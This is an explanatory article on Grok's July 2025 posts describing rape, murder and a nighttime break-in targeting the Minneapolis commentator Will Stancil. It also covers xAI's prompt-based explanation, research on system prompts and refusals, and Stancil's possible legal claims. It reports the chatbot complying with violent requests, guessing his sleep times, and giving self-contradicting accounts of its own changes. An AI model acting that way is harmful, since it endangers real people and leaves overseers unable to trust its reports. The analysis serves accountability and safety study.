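# Grok's violent posts about Will Stancil, July 2025: the event, xAI's explanation and the question of responsibility

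## What did Grok post about Will Stancil?

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted on the social network X descriptions of the rape and murder of Will Stancil, a Minneapolis lawyer and political commentator. It also posted advice on breaking into his home. X users had asked for this material, and Grok replied publicly from the same account that praised Adolf Hitler that day. xAI switched off the account's replies that afternoon, began removing posts and later apologised.

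Stancil, then 39, is a lawyer and policy researcher who writes on X mostly about urban planning and politics. He ran unsuccessfully for the Minnesota House of Representatives as a Democrat in 2024. MPR News' *Social media AI bot targets Minneapolis attorney and liberal political commentator* reported that he had 100,000 followers on X. He had faced abuse there before. In The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025), he describes getting replies from "hundreds and hundreds of literal neo-Nazis" to anything he writes. He told the paper he stayed because politicians and journalists still spend a lot of time on the site.

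Grok dates from November 2023. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. People can use it in a private chat, much as they use ChatGPT, or they can call it up in public. For that, a user types "@grok" in a post on X, and the @grok account replies underneath, where anyone reading the thread can see the answer, including the person it is about. xAI sets up @grok differently from the private chat. In the statement it later published on X, xAI wrote that the trouble of 8 July affected none of its other services. (xAI owned X at the time. It became part of SpaceX in February 2026 and now has another name.)

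xAI's software puts a block of instructions, called the system prompt, in front of a user's message before it reaches the model. Users normally do not see these instructions. Mark Riedl, a professor of computing at Georgia Tech, told Morrow and Eadicicco in *Grok’s antisemitic outbursts reflect a problem with AI chatbots* that when someone asks for puppy names, for example, the model receives a much longer text that begins by telling it its name and how to behave. A model refuses when it declines to carry out a request, usually because its developer trained or instructed it to decline requests of that kind. According to Stancil, Grok used to refuse requests for violent content about him.

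### From the announcement to the first violent posts

On Friday 4 July (Fox Business, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, goes on antisemitic tirade*), Musk announced on X that Grok had improved "significantly" and that users should notice a difference. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that xAI also changed the bot's public instructions over that holiday weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July (1 a.m. on Tuesday in Minneapolis), an update to the software around @grok went live, and xAI later blamed that update for everything that followed.

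Grok's antisemitic posts drew notice first. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* describes a widely read thread in which Grok claimed to identify a woman in a video still, tagged an apparently unrelated X account, and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. The account used the surname Steinberg, and Grok added "every damn time". When users asked what that meant, it answered with stereotypes about Jews. Another user asked which historical figure would best deal with "this problem", and Grok named Hitler. It began calling itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game Wolfenstein, and neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust.

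Stancil was among the first to raise the alarm about these posts, which seems to be how he became a subject of them. The only account of the order of events is *Grok Will Stancil Rape Threats / Lawsuit* (2025), an entry in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of memes. Its editors were still checking the entry, so the sequence is plausible but unconfirmed. A user asked @grok a hostile question about Stancil under one of his posts. Stancil joined the thread and asked why Grok had begun to end its replies with barbs such as "Truth hurts". A second user shared the quarrel, tagged Grok and jeered that Stancil was losing. Grok replied that it was "just getting started" and asked, "Who's next for a roast?"

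In the thread as Know Your Meme reproduces it, nobody had asked for a roast before Grok offered one. Users then asked Grok to roast Stancil, wording their requests so that the insults turned into scenes of Grok sexually assaulting him. The users introduced the sexual violence, at least at the start.

Stancil posted screenshots and asked @grok why it would now publish rape fantasies at the request of racist accounts when it would not two days earlier. Grok replied that "Elon's recent tweaks" had "dialed back the woke filters". News reports widely repeated this line, but it is poor evidence of what had changed inside xAI. A chatbot composes answers about its own settings the same way it composes any other answer, and Stancil noticed that Grok also denied writing things it had written moments before.

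### The break-in post

*Grok's latest disturbing messages* (Lubin) reports that the post that alarmed Stancil most came after he had drawn attention to an earlier violent one. A user asked @grok for a plan to break into Stancil's home at night. The same request asked about the risk of infection, which made it plain that the user was writing about rape. Grok answered both parts, and gave more detail about getting through the door when asked. *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, adds that the same user then asked how to assault Stancil, that Grok answered this too, and that other users then joined in. The account that made the requests has since disappeared from X.

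Grok also guessed when Stancil would be asleep, based on the times of his posts over the previous 30 days. The user did not ask about Stancil's sleep in any of the requests that reporters quoted, but may have done so in another. Anyone could have made the same guess by scrolling through his timeline. Still, it was the most personal detail in the exchange, since the advice about the door would have applied to many houses, and Grok gave it to someone who had just asked how to get into his home.

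Grok also added disclaimers. Mediaite's *X User Threatens Lawsuit After Elon Musk’s ‘Grok’ AI Gives Step-by-Step Instructions* quotes several: the plan was hypothetical, burglary was a felony, Stancil "might sue", and readers should "stay legal, folks". A model might include such warnings when it refuses a request. Grok included them with the instructions, so whatever in the model produced the warnings did not prevent it from giving the instructions.

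Stancil reposted a screenshot of the exchange with the words "okay lawyer time I guess". Mediaite dates the repost to Tuesday, but TheWrap's *X User Threatens to Sue Elon Musk After Grok AI Devises Plan* dates it to Wednesday.

### How many posts, and on whose word

Stancil told The Minnesota Star Tribune that he had counted hundreds of violent posts by the end of the day, and he spoke to Saeedy of "hundreds and hundreds of tweets from Grok". No one else seems to have published a count. The Star Tribune also uses "hundreds" for the number of users who, by Stancil's count, made requests, while Morrow and Eadicicco write only of "several users". These accounts could all be true, since one persistent user can draw dozens of replies out of a chatbot. Stancil told MPR News that he "couldn't even keep up" with the volume of posts, which suggests that his count was rough.

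The evidence is strongest for the break-in exchange. Several news organisations quote the same wording, and Lubin reported that the replies were still on X the next morning. There is also good evidence for the sexual assault posts. Morrow and Eadicicco judged most of Grok's answers to the violent requests too graphic to quote in detail, and *Grok, Garcia, and Liability for Rogue AI* (Butler, 2025), an article for a University of Minnesota law journal, cites screenshots that Butler keeps on file because X was taking the posts down.

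The public evidence for Grok's posts about murdering Stancil and disposing of his body is mostly his own description. He told The Minnesota Star Tribune that someone had got Grok to describe his murder and that users had asked how to hide a body without leaving traces. Mediaite's *Local News Interviews Will Stancil About Elon Musk’s Grok* quotes a television interview with the local station KARE 11 in which he said that Grok had given advice on disposing of his body. There is no particular reason to doubt him, because he had screenshots, thousands of people could have seen the posts, and xAI has had a motive to correct him if he was wrong. But readers can check much less of the wording of these posts than of those about the break-in.

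The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk faces legal threat after Grok AI posts graphic comments* reports that Stancil said Grok began bringing him up in answers to unrelated questions soon after he criticised its antisemitic posts. If so, Grok produced some of the abuse without a user asking for it. The claim calls for caution because it appears only in that report and rests on his word alone. The violent posts that other outlets quote at any length were all replies to users who had asked for them.

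### The shutdown and the deletions

xAI disabled @grok at about 3:13 p.m. Pacific time on Tuesday 8 July, some 16 hours after the update went live. It was then early evening in Minneapolis. From the outside the halt looked gradual: NPR observed that the account stopped giving text answers and produced only images, and then stopped producing those as well. That night a post on the official Grok account announced that the company was "actively working to remove the inappropriate posts" and had taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X. It did not mention Stancil.

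Lubin found the break-in replies still online on Wednesday morning, though many posts from the "roast" thread had been deleted by Wednesday, according to Know Your Meme. The break-in post had disappeared by the time The Advocate published *Elon Musk's Grok AI gave instructions how to rob and rape*, which had to rely on a screenshot. The deletions took threatening material about a private citizen out of public view, but they also left the fullest record of it with X, xAI and the people who had saved copies, especially Stancil.

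On Wednesday 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, resigned without giving a reason. That evening Stancil scrolled through his notifications for KARE 11's camera and said, "Just, threats, threats, threats." When CNN asked Grok about the episode the same day, it denied ever threatening to rape Stancil or anyone else. When The Advocate asked, Grok requested evidence. Neither answer is good evidence of what Grok posted, because a language model has no memory of its posts in other threads unless someone supplies the text. Late that night Musk presented Grok 4, the next version of the model, without directly addressing what had happened the day before.

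### Why Stancil thought the danger was real

Less than four weeks earlier, in the early hours of 14 June, a gunman had shot and killed Melissa Hortman, a Democratic member of the Minnesota House and its former speaker, and her husband Mark at their home in a suburb of Minneapolis. The same night he shot and seriously wounded John Hoffman, a Democratic state senator, and Hoffman's wife Yvette at their home. Investigators said he had also visited the homes of two other state lawmakers. He later pleaded guilty to federal charges.

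Stancil had run for the same chamber, for the same party, the year before. He did not see a public discussion of how to get into his home and when he would be asleep as an ordinary online insult, whatever the person who started it intended. No one is reported to have acted on the posts.

Stancil was frightened by Grok's audience. "Who cares, [Grok is] a robot," he told The Minnesota Star Tribune. He described a cycle in which an extreme and violent community that already existed on X asked Grok for something vile, got it at once and in public, and came back for something worse. He called it a "feeding frenzy" with "a mob atmosphere". Similar people had been sending him abuse for years, but they had needed to write it themselves. Now X's own chatbot wrote it for them, and each reply showed everyone else in the thread what they could get. He said the people typing the requests were real, and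 that Minnesota had just learned that "some people are capable of extreme violence."

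## Why did Grok comply, and does xAI's explanation hold?

xAI blamed old instructions that an update had put back into @grok's system prompt. According to the company, three of them led Grok to follow the mood of a thread when it should have refused. That is probably right about what set off the events of 8 July. It leaves open why a few lines of text were enough to undo Grok's refusals, and xAI published no test results with which outsiders could check its account.

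### Three explanations in four days

When xAI announced on Tuesday night that it was removing posts, it did not say what had caused them. Its statement, which Peters quotes in *Grok stops posting text after flood of antisemitism and Hitler praise*, did mention training. xAI said it was "training only truth-seeking" and could rely on X's users to help it "update the model where training could be improved". Three days later the company blamed the prompt alone.

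In between, Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". This accurately describes the Stancil posts, which Grok wrote at users' request. But any bot that writes a rape scene about a real person on request is too compliant, and Musk did not explain why Grok had become so that week.

Musk also partly blamed the users. Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that Musk "isn't necessarily wrong", because developers struggle to guard against jailbreaks (wordings that trick a model out of refusing). But he did not think jailbreaks fully explained the pro-Nazi posts. They explain the break-in post even less, because the requests that reporters quoted contain hardly any trickery. The user asked for a plan, and one prompt in The Minnesota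 Star Tribune merely opens with "hypothetically". However, posts to Grok can carry invisible instructions, so a screenshot may not show everything the model received.

xAI issued its apology late on Friday 11 July according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), and early on Saturday according to Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, probably because the two reports used different time zones. The company apologised for "the horrific behavior that many experienced" and switched the @grok account back on. It also thanked the users who had helped to identify "the abuse of @grok functionality", according to The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025).

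### The post-mortem, step by step

The rest of the thread was a post-mortem, in which xAI explained what went wrong, why, and what it had changed. xAI (2025) located the fault in "a code path upstream of the @grok bot", meaning software that handles a post before the language model does. It said Monday night's update to this code had unexpectedly added deprecated instructions, old prompt text that was meant to be out of use.

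The block had eleven instructions. Several look harmless, such as those telling Grok to reply in the language of the post, give no links, and make no promises to users. Others gave Grok a character, describing it as "maximally based" (internet slang for outspoken and indifferent to disapproval), free to joke, and sceptical of mainstream authority.

xAI's staff noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July and then ran ablations, tests that remove one part of a system at a time to see which part causes an effect. Here that presumably meant giving the model the same threads with one instruction missing and comparing the replies. The company singled out three lines, which told Grok to:

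- "tell it like it is" without worrying about whom that might offend among the politically correct;
- match its reply to the tone, context and language of the post it was answering;
- reply "just like a human, keep it engaging" and not repeat what the post already contained.

xAI wrote that these lines made Grok set aside its "core values" to be engaging, and so produce "unethical or controversial opinions". They also made it reinforce any leanings that users had already brought out in a thread, hate speech included. Finally, they made it give priority to earlier posts in the thread "as opposed to responding responsibly or refusing to respond to unsavory requests".

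Outside reports of when Grok's text replies stopped agree with xAI's figure of 16 hours. NPR put the halt on Tuesday afternoon and Gold and Saeedy put it on Tuesday evening, but both fit a halt at 3:13 p.m. in California, which is 6:13 p.m. in New York.

Only xAI can confirm when the 16 hours began, and some of Grok's antisemitic posts are older. *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, an article from The Verge, quotes replies about Jewish executives in Hollywood that Grok posted before Sunday evening, more than a day before the update, so the old instructions cannot have caused them. The violent posts about Stancil do fit within the 16 hours, since no report dates any of them to before the update.

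xAI wrote that after the shutdown it deleted the block, simulated the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies, and added monitoring and pre-release checks. It also described the evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) that a new model goes through before it reaches @grok. It did not say whether Monday night's code change had gone through the same tests.

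### How well it fits Stancil's case

Most of xAI's post-mortem concerns opinions and hate speech, which doesn't explain why Grok gave advice on getting through someone's front door. The claim that Grok followed the thread when it should have refused does fit the Stancil case, and it closely matches the "roast" thread. Users were jeering, Grok had instructions to reflect their tone and stay engaging, and each new request went further. Even Grok's unprompted offer to roast somebody seems to follow from the instruction to be engaging.

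The break-in exchange fits xAI's explanation less well, because the user asked for practical help and most of the tone came from the request. One detail does match the old block, which included an instruction to make uncertainty clear and give reasons when guessing. When Grok guessed about Stancil's sleep, it used the word "likely" and cited his posting patterns. This is slight support, because chatbots often write that way without instructions.

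xAI never mentioned Stancil. Nor does the thread contain a word about rape, threats against individuals or advice on breaking into a home. "Unsavory requests" is the nearest it comes. This affects the explanation as well as the apology, because xAI did not specify which threads it used in its tests. If its engineers worked only with the antisemitic ones, their ablations are no direct evidence of why Grok told a stranger how to get into Stancil's home.

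### The line that early reports blamed

Much of the early coverage pointed to a different instruction, the "politically incorrect" line. xAI had been publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, since the "white genocide" incident in May. At 7:01 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday 6 July, it added several lines there, including this one. The full line applied only to claims that were "well substantiated". Another new line was an instruction to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased. Peters found that the "politically incorrect" line was gone by 9:50 p.m. Eastern on 8 July.

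The timing made the line an obvious likely cause, and it was the prompt change experts discussed with reporters that week. But Lawler pointed out in *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown* that the instructions xAI later blamed are separate from the ones it had added on Sunday. They are easy to confuse because both mention political correctness.

xAI soon restored the Sunday line in a stricter form. The new prompt, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes it, still encouraged politically incorrect claims if "empirical evidence" supported them. It also told Grok not to engage directly with users who seemed to be provoking or manipulating it. A company that privately thought the Sunday line had caused the disaster would hardly have put it back within days.

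However, xAI's own statement is the only evidence that the three lines it blamed were in Grok's prompt. The programmer Simon Willison reported in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (2025) that the "tell it like it is" sentence is absent from the history of xAI's published prompts. But xAI updated that repository by hand, so an instruction could have been in use without appearing there. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), an article on a Chinese developers' site, reproduces the prompts as they stood on 16 May. That copy contains two of the eleven instructions word for word, the one about scepticism towards mainstream authority and one about not stating the obvious, so part of the block was older xAI text.

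### Was a change of prompt enough?

Two facts support xAI's explanation. Stancil said that Grok used to refuse violent requests about him, so something changed quickly. In a 9 July blog post, *No, Grok, No*, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that by all reports the private Grok was behaving normally. A fault in software that served only the public bot would produce that pattern.

Neither fact singles out Monday night's update. When Stancil asked on Tuesday why Grok had refused "two days ago", he was talking about Sunday, when xAI changed the public prompt. A refusal on Monday, after the prompt change but before the update, would help separate their effects, but nobody has reported one. The private chat rules out only a change that both versions of Grok shared. Wyatt Walls, who tests language models, suggested that xAI had moved @grok to Grok 4 before announcing it. Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please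 stand up?* gives Walls's reasons, which were that @grok had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein as though it were Musk, and that users then discovered that Grok 4 consulted Musk's posts before offering opinions. This evidence is weak, but a change of model on the public account alone would also have left the private chat unaffected. The main evidence against Walls's suggestion is xAI's denial that the model was involved.

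"I don't believe that this change alone could cause what happened," Mowshowitz wrote. He was very confident that the same words would not have had that effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and he presumed that xAI had also fine-tuned Grok, training it further on selected examples. Messing also thought a change in training was a more likely cause than a prompt. He told Engadget that if one system prompt was all that kept Grok from Nazi rhetoric, that was "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". Both men were responding to the Sunday line, before anyone outside xAI had seen the other three. An instruction to mirror the tone of a hostile thread is much more dangerous than permission to make well-substantiated claims, so their doubts apply less strongly to the post-mortem than to the theory that the Sunday line alone was responsible.

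Outside experts also pointed to Grok's training data. Mark Riedl, the Georgia Tech professor, told Morrow and Eadicicco that a model can talk about conspiracy theories only if its training included them, perhaps from forums such as 4chan. Jesse Glass, a researcher at the company Decide AI, thought Grok had seen a disproportionate amount of such text. Neither had direct knowledge of xAI's methods. PolitiFact adds that in June Musk had asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on, and received many falsehoods. The training data may explain how Grok was able to write the posts, but not why it wrote them when it did, unless xAI also changed the model that week. Riedl also thought the prompt mattered. He said that added words often have little effect on a model but sometimes "push it over a tipping point".

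Later research supports both halves of that remark. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under system prompts with different priorities, such as answering directly or refusing anything harmful. They recorded how often a model refused unsafe requests (the hit rate, *H*) and safe ones (the false-alarm rate, *FA*), and computed two quantities:

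*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)]

Here *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A higher *d′* means the model's refusals better separate unsafe requests from safe ones, while a higher *c* means the model is less likely to refuse any request, safe or unsafe. Prompts mostly affected *c*, which averaged 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering. The shift was in the same direction in all 13 models.

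So a prompt can make a model refuse less without making it worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. That would fit Grok's break-in post, which included warnings that burglary is a crime. But the average effect was modest. By these formulas, a model with a *d′* of 2.4, about the average in the study, would refuse roughly 82% of unsafe requests under the refusing prompts and 74% under the answering ones. Differences between models had a much larger effect on *c* (0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1) than differences between kinds of prompt (0.29). Grok was not among the 13 models tested, and no prompt in the study included an instruction as reckless as mirroring a hostile user, so xAI's three lines could have had a larger effect.

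Two other papers provide similar evidence. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports that changing only the system prompt could substantially raise or lower refusals, although it studies models that refuse too much. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models with an assigned character were at first more likely to follow harmful requests than the same models without one, and the old block gave Grok something like a character.

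*@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about @grok itself. It covers more than a million posts from the account's public threads between March and early October 2025. Software flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic, and three people read them all. In these replies, Grok tended either to play a character at a user's request or to pick up a user's hostile and profane language. The second behavior is very nearly what xAI blamed. But one insult quoted in the paper refers to "today, March 17", almost four months before the update, so Grok could already turn abusive without the old instructions.

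Migliarini and colleagues found no threats in the flagged replies, and no case where Grok complied with a direct request for dangerous instructions. That makes the Stancil posts look unusual for Grok, as xAI maintains. But the researchers warn that X may have removed the worst posts before they could collect them, and X did delete many of the posts about Stancil.

The evidence suggests that a prompt change probably triggered the posts and that Grok's training was probably part of the cause. Ablations can show that Grok stopped misbehaving when xAI removed three lines from the prompt, but not that a model with firmer refusals would have misbehaved with those lines in place, which Mowshowitz doubted. The tests xAI described therefore do not establish its claim that the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

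### Grok's own explanations

Grok's apparent confession to Stancil about "Elon's recent tweaks" is weak evidence of what xAI had changed, because a cocky answer like this was likely whatever the truth was. A model receives its current system prompt and can sometimes repeat it, but it normally has no earlier version to compare it with and cannot look up what its developer changed in training. Stancil had already told Grok in his question that something was different. Musk had advertised an improvement four days before, and the old instructions, if xAI is right about them, required Grok to be engaging and to mention related news.

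Grok's later answers changed with the information available to it. After its denial to CNN, it still referred to "those responses" and called itself "a different iteration". After The Advocate showed it news coverage, it wrote of "a specific system update or unintended behavior". After xAI apologized, Grok told users about a bug and "deprecated code", the company's own wording. In a 15 July statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI described the same weakness in Grok 4, saying that when the model was asked for its surname, it searched the internet and returned the "MechaHitler" meme.

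Such answers can still be right. During the May incident, Grok told the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci that someone had altered its prompt, and produced the supposed text. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* warned readers not to trust it, although xAI had by then essentially confirmed that someone had changed the prompt. xAI had also changed Grok's instructions in July. But Grok could have given Stancil the same answer even if xAI had changed nothing, so neither its "confession" nor its denial to CNN is good evidence for or against the company.

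## Could Stancil have won a lawsuit against xAI?

Stancil would probably not have won much money from xAI, because nobody attacked him and American courts seldom award damages for fear alone. He had a better chance of reaching discovery, the stage when each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions. He seems to have wanted that most. "I want to do discovery on why Grok is suddenly doing this," he wrote, according to The Express Tribune.

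Stancil's remarks that week outlined a product liability claim. Under product liability law, a maker is responsible for harm caused by a defect in its product, including a design defect. He told MPR News that if someone takes the seat belts off a roller coaster, it is "completely predictable that someone's gonna get tossed out eventually". In the KARE 11 interview, which TheWrap quotes, he said that Musk had made "a policy decision about his product" and that the threats were a predictable result.

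MPR News reported that Stancil was in the "beginning phases" of legal action, while other outlets wrote only that he was considering it. News reports don't seem to mention him filing a suit. He might have filed one that nobody covered, or he and xAI might have settled privately, but no evidence suggests either.

### Whose words were they?

xAI's first defence would probably have been Section 230, the US law that generally protects online services from liability for content provided by someone else. It would have blocked most claims against X over threats that users typed themselves. Grok's replies are different, because xAI's own model wrote them. The statute treats as a provider anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content, so a user and xAI could both be providers of the same post.

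xAI could have answered that users picked the target, picked the crime and asked for the text, and that Grok was only their tool. This argument has some force for the "roast" thread, where users steered the insults towards sexual assault. It is much weaker for the break-in post. The user asked for a plan, but the model supplied the steps for picking the lock and the guess about when Stancil would be asleep.

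In February 2023, during a Supreme Court argument about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 does not protect text that an AI system generates. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have taken the same view. Their opinions and Gorsuch's remark do not bind courts, but Section 230 probably would not have blocked a lawsuit by Stancil.

### Threats, incitement and instructions

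The First Amendment would have been harder to overcome. It limits private lawsuits as well as prosecutions, and it protects most hateful speech. In the Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’* (2025), Stanford law professor Nate Persily said broad limits on hateful but legal speech by AI tools would be unconstitutional. He thought a judge might be more open to holding a developer liable for libel. But libel requires a false statement of fact, and neither a rape fantasy nor a burglary plan is a statement of fact.

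The Constitution does not protect true threats. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a criminal case, the Supreme Court held that the speaker must at least have consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence. Grok's scenes presented Grok itself as the attacker, but a chatbot cannot physically attack anyone, and a court would have had to look for that recklessness among xAI's staff. The posts also fit poorly as incitement. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the speech must be directed at producing imminent crime and be likely to produce it, and Grok's output had included a warning not to commit crimes.

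Instructions for a crime can also lose protection. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed families to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a reader used it to murder three people. The case is the most useful precedent for Stancil's claim over the break-in post, but it differs in two important ways. The publisher conceded, for the purposes of the argument, that it intended criminals to use the book, and a criminal did use it.

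Persily thought the bigger question was whether Grok's rants came from mass prodding by users or from instructions that were flawed all along. He said it is "less interesting" that people can trick a chatbot into saying terrible things, unless that shows how the model normally performs. The distinction matters more to fault than to free speech. A company can argue that it did not foresee an ingenious trick, but that argument would be much harder to make about an ordinary request that its own instructions had made Grok more likely to obey. xAI's admission about those instructions would have helped Stancil on that point.

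### Fault and injury under Minnesota law

Stancil's roller-coaster comparison fits Minnesota's design-defect law. In *Bilotta v. Kelley Co.* (1984), the state's supreme court required manufacturers to take reasonable care to protect anyone likely to be exposed to a product's dangers, including dangers from foreseeable misuse. Stancil therefore did not need to be a Grok user. He could also have pointed to an earlier, safer design, since Grok had refused such requests until that week. Those refusals might have been better evidence than xAI's later removal of the three instructions, because American courts generally do not accept repairs made after an accident as proof of a defect.

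However, product liability normally compensates people for bodily injury or damaged property, and Stancil had suffered neither. An ordinary negligence claim would have faced a similar obstacle. Minnesota usually allows claims for carelessly caused distress only if the victim was in danger of physical impact, reasonably feared for his safety and developed physical symptoms. Stancil had reason to be afraid so soon after the Hortman killings, but no one is known to have gone to his door.

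A claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress does not require physical danger, and it covers reckless as well as intentional conduct. The conduct must be extreme and outrageous, and the distress so severe that no reasonable person could be expected to endure it. Minnesota courts apply that test strictly. In *Hubbard v. United Press International* (1983), the state's supreme court overturned an employee's award even though he had described depression and physical illness.

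Stancil could have argued that xAI was reckless, because its staff noticed bad replies hours before the company switched @grok off. Discovery could have shown who had seen the posts about him by then and why the account was still running. It might also have turned up earlier warnings. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports a suit by Devin Kim, an engineer who claims he repeatedly complained to his supervisors that xAI was neglecting safety while developing Grok. He says xAI fired him in September 2025. These are allegations, and any complaints he made after 8 July would not help show what the company knew that day.

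Stancil would have found it harder to prove that his distress was severe, partly because of what he had told The Minnesota Star Tribune. He had dismissed Grok as a robot, so xAI's lawyers could have argued that the users, not the chatbot, frightened him. They could also have cited his decision to stay on X to argue that he could endure the distress.

Stancil's public profile would also have hurt his case. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that a televangelist could not collect damages for distress over an obscene parody, because he was a public figure and the parody made no believable claim of fact. Stancil, a former candidate with 100,000 followers, would probably count as a public figure in a political quarrel. xAI could have defended the roasts as parody, but it could hardly have defended the directions for opening a lock that way.

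### The argument from *Garcia*

Butler argues that people in Stancil's position should sue AI companies for defective products. Butler relies on *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about Sewell Setzer III, a teenager who killed himself in February 2024 after becoming addicted to chatting with fictional characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company over its lack of safeguards. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case and allowed the product claim to proceed because, on Garcia's account, the harm was possible only through defects in the app's design. The judge also declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, which weakened the company's First Amendment defence.

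Butler prefers product liability suits to suits against individual users because filters stop the harm at its source. That makes sense for Grok, since one change by xAI could have done more for Stancil than suing hundreds of users. He would also have struggled to find some of them, because the account behind the break-in requests is gone.

But *Garcia* offers less support than Butler suggests. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and this judge said only that she was not yet prepared to call the output speech. Character Technologies had not relied on Section 230 in its motion, so she did not rule on that defence. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court reviewed her ruling. A Florida trial judge's ruling also would not bind a court in Minnesota or Texas.

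The facts also differ, since Setzer used the app and died. More importantly, the judge distinguished defects in the app, such as missing age checks, from the ideas and expressions in its conversations, which product law generally does not cover. Stancil's complaint was about what Grok wrote. He could have answered that the system prompt is part of Grok's design and that the posts only showed the defect, much as a crash shows that a brake has failed. That is a reasonable argument, and *Garcia* left it open.

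### Where he would have had to sue

Stancil used X, whose terms of service have required users since November 2024 to sue in the federal courts of northern Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. X's headquarters are outside that district. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that the choice was "a form of judge shopping". The terms have also long capped what a user can recover at the greater of $100 or what the user paid over the previous six months, although courts often refuse to apply such caps to deliberate or reckless harm.

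Ashley St. Clair's lawsuit against xAI shows how much trouble the Texas clause can cause. St. Clair, a conservative influencer who has a child with Musk, sued in New York in January 2026 after X users had Grok turn her photographs into sexualised images. Like Stancil, she was harmed by other people's requests. *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk’s ex* (Nolan, 2026) reports that she argued X's terms did not apply because she was not suing over her own use of the platform. The argument has not kept her case in New York. *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in July the judge refused to pause its transfer to Texas while she petitioned an appeals court.

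xAI also sued her in Texas for having sued in New York. Her lawyers called this "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026), and in August the company asked the court to keep that case alive. Stancil might have faced the same response, which would have made a suit with small likely damages even less attractive.

Four plaintiffs in California have done better so far. They filed a proposed class action in San José over sexualised images, and xAI argued that the three X users among them had accepted the Texas clause by twice clicking "Got it" on a notice. Their lawyers answered that xAI had not proved this, and that one man had opened his account in 2009 under terms that did not bind him to later versions. In late September 2026 the judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or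 Transferred*. Stancil was also on the site before the Texas clause, when it was still called Twitter, so he might have made a similar argument.

PPC Land reports a third ruling, in the privacy case *Skaggs v. X.AI*. In August 2026 another judge in San José held that xAI's own terms for Grok did not bind a user because the sign-up page and chat screen displayed them too faintly. The ruling would have helped Stancil only if xAI had relied on those terms instead of X's.

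Stancil may still be able to sue. Minnesota allows six years for most negligence claims and Texas allows two, so neither deadline had passed by early December 2026. However, a contract can set a shorter deadline.

### Would the claims over images work for text?

None of these rulings on where to sue decided whether xAI is liable for what Grok produces. St. Clair argues that xAI released its tools without regard for damage that was "completely foreseeable". The San José plaintiffs similarly claim that xAI knew of the danger and failed to add safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). Both arguments would apply to violent text. A separate class action brought for minors goes further and alleges that xAI knowingly designed and profited from a generator of abuse images, according to Lieff Cabraser (2026), one of the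 law firms behind the suit.

Plaintiffs suing over images have an advantage that Stancil lacked, because laws already ban much of the material. Sexual images of real children are illegal, and in May 2025 Congress made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. Minnesota banned AI "nudification" a year later. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office reports in *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) that xAI has twice failed to get a court to block the ban. None of these laws covers a written rape fantasy about an adult.

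The nearest parallel involving text is the conservative activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google over false statements that its AI had made about him. In July 2026, Google lost its bid to end the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). This suggests that a company may have to defend in court what its model writes. But a defamation claim would not have covered a plan to break into Stancil's home.

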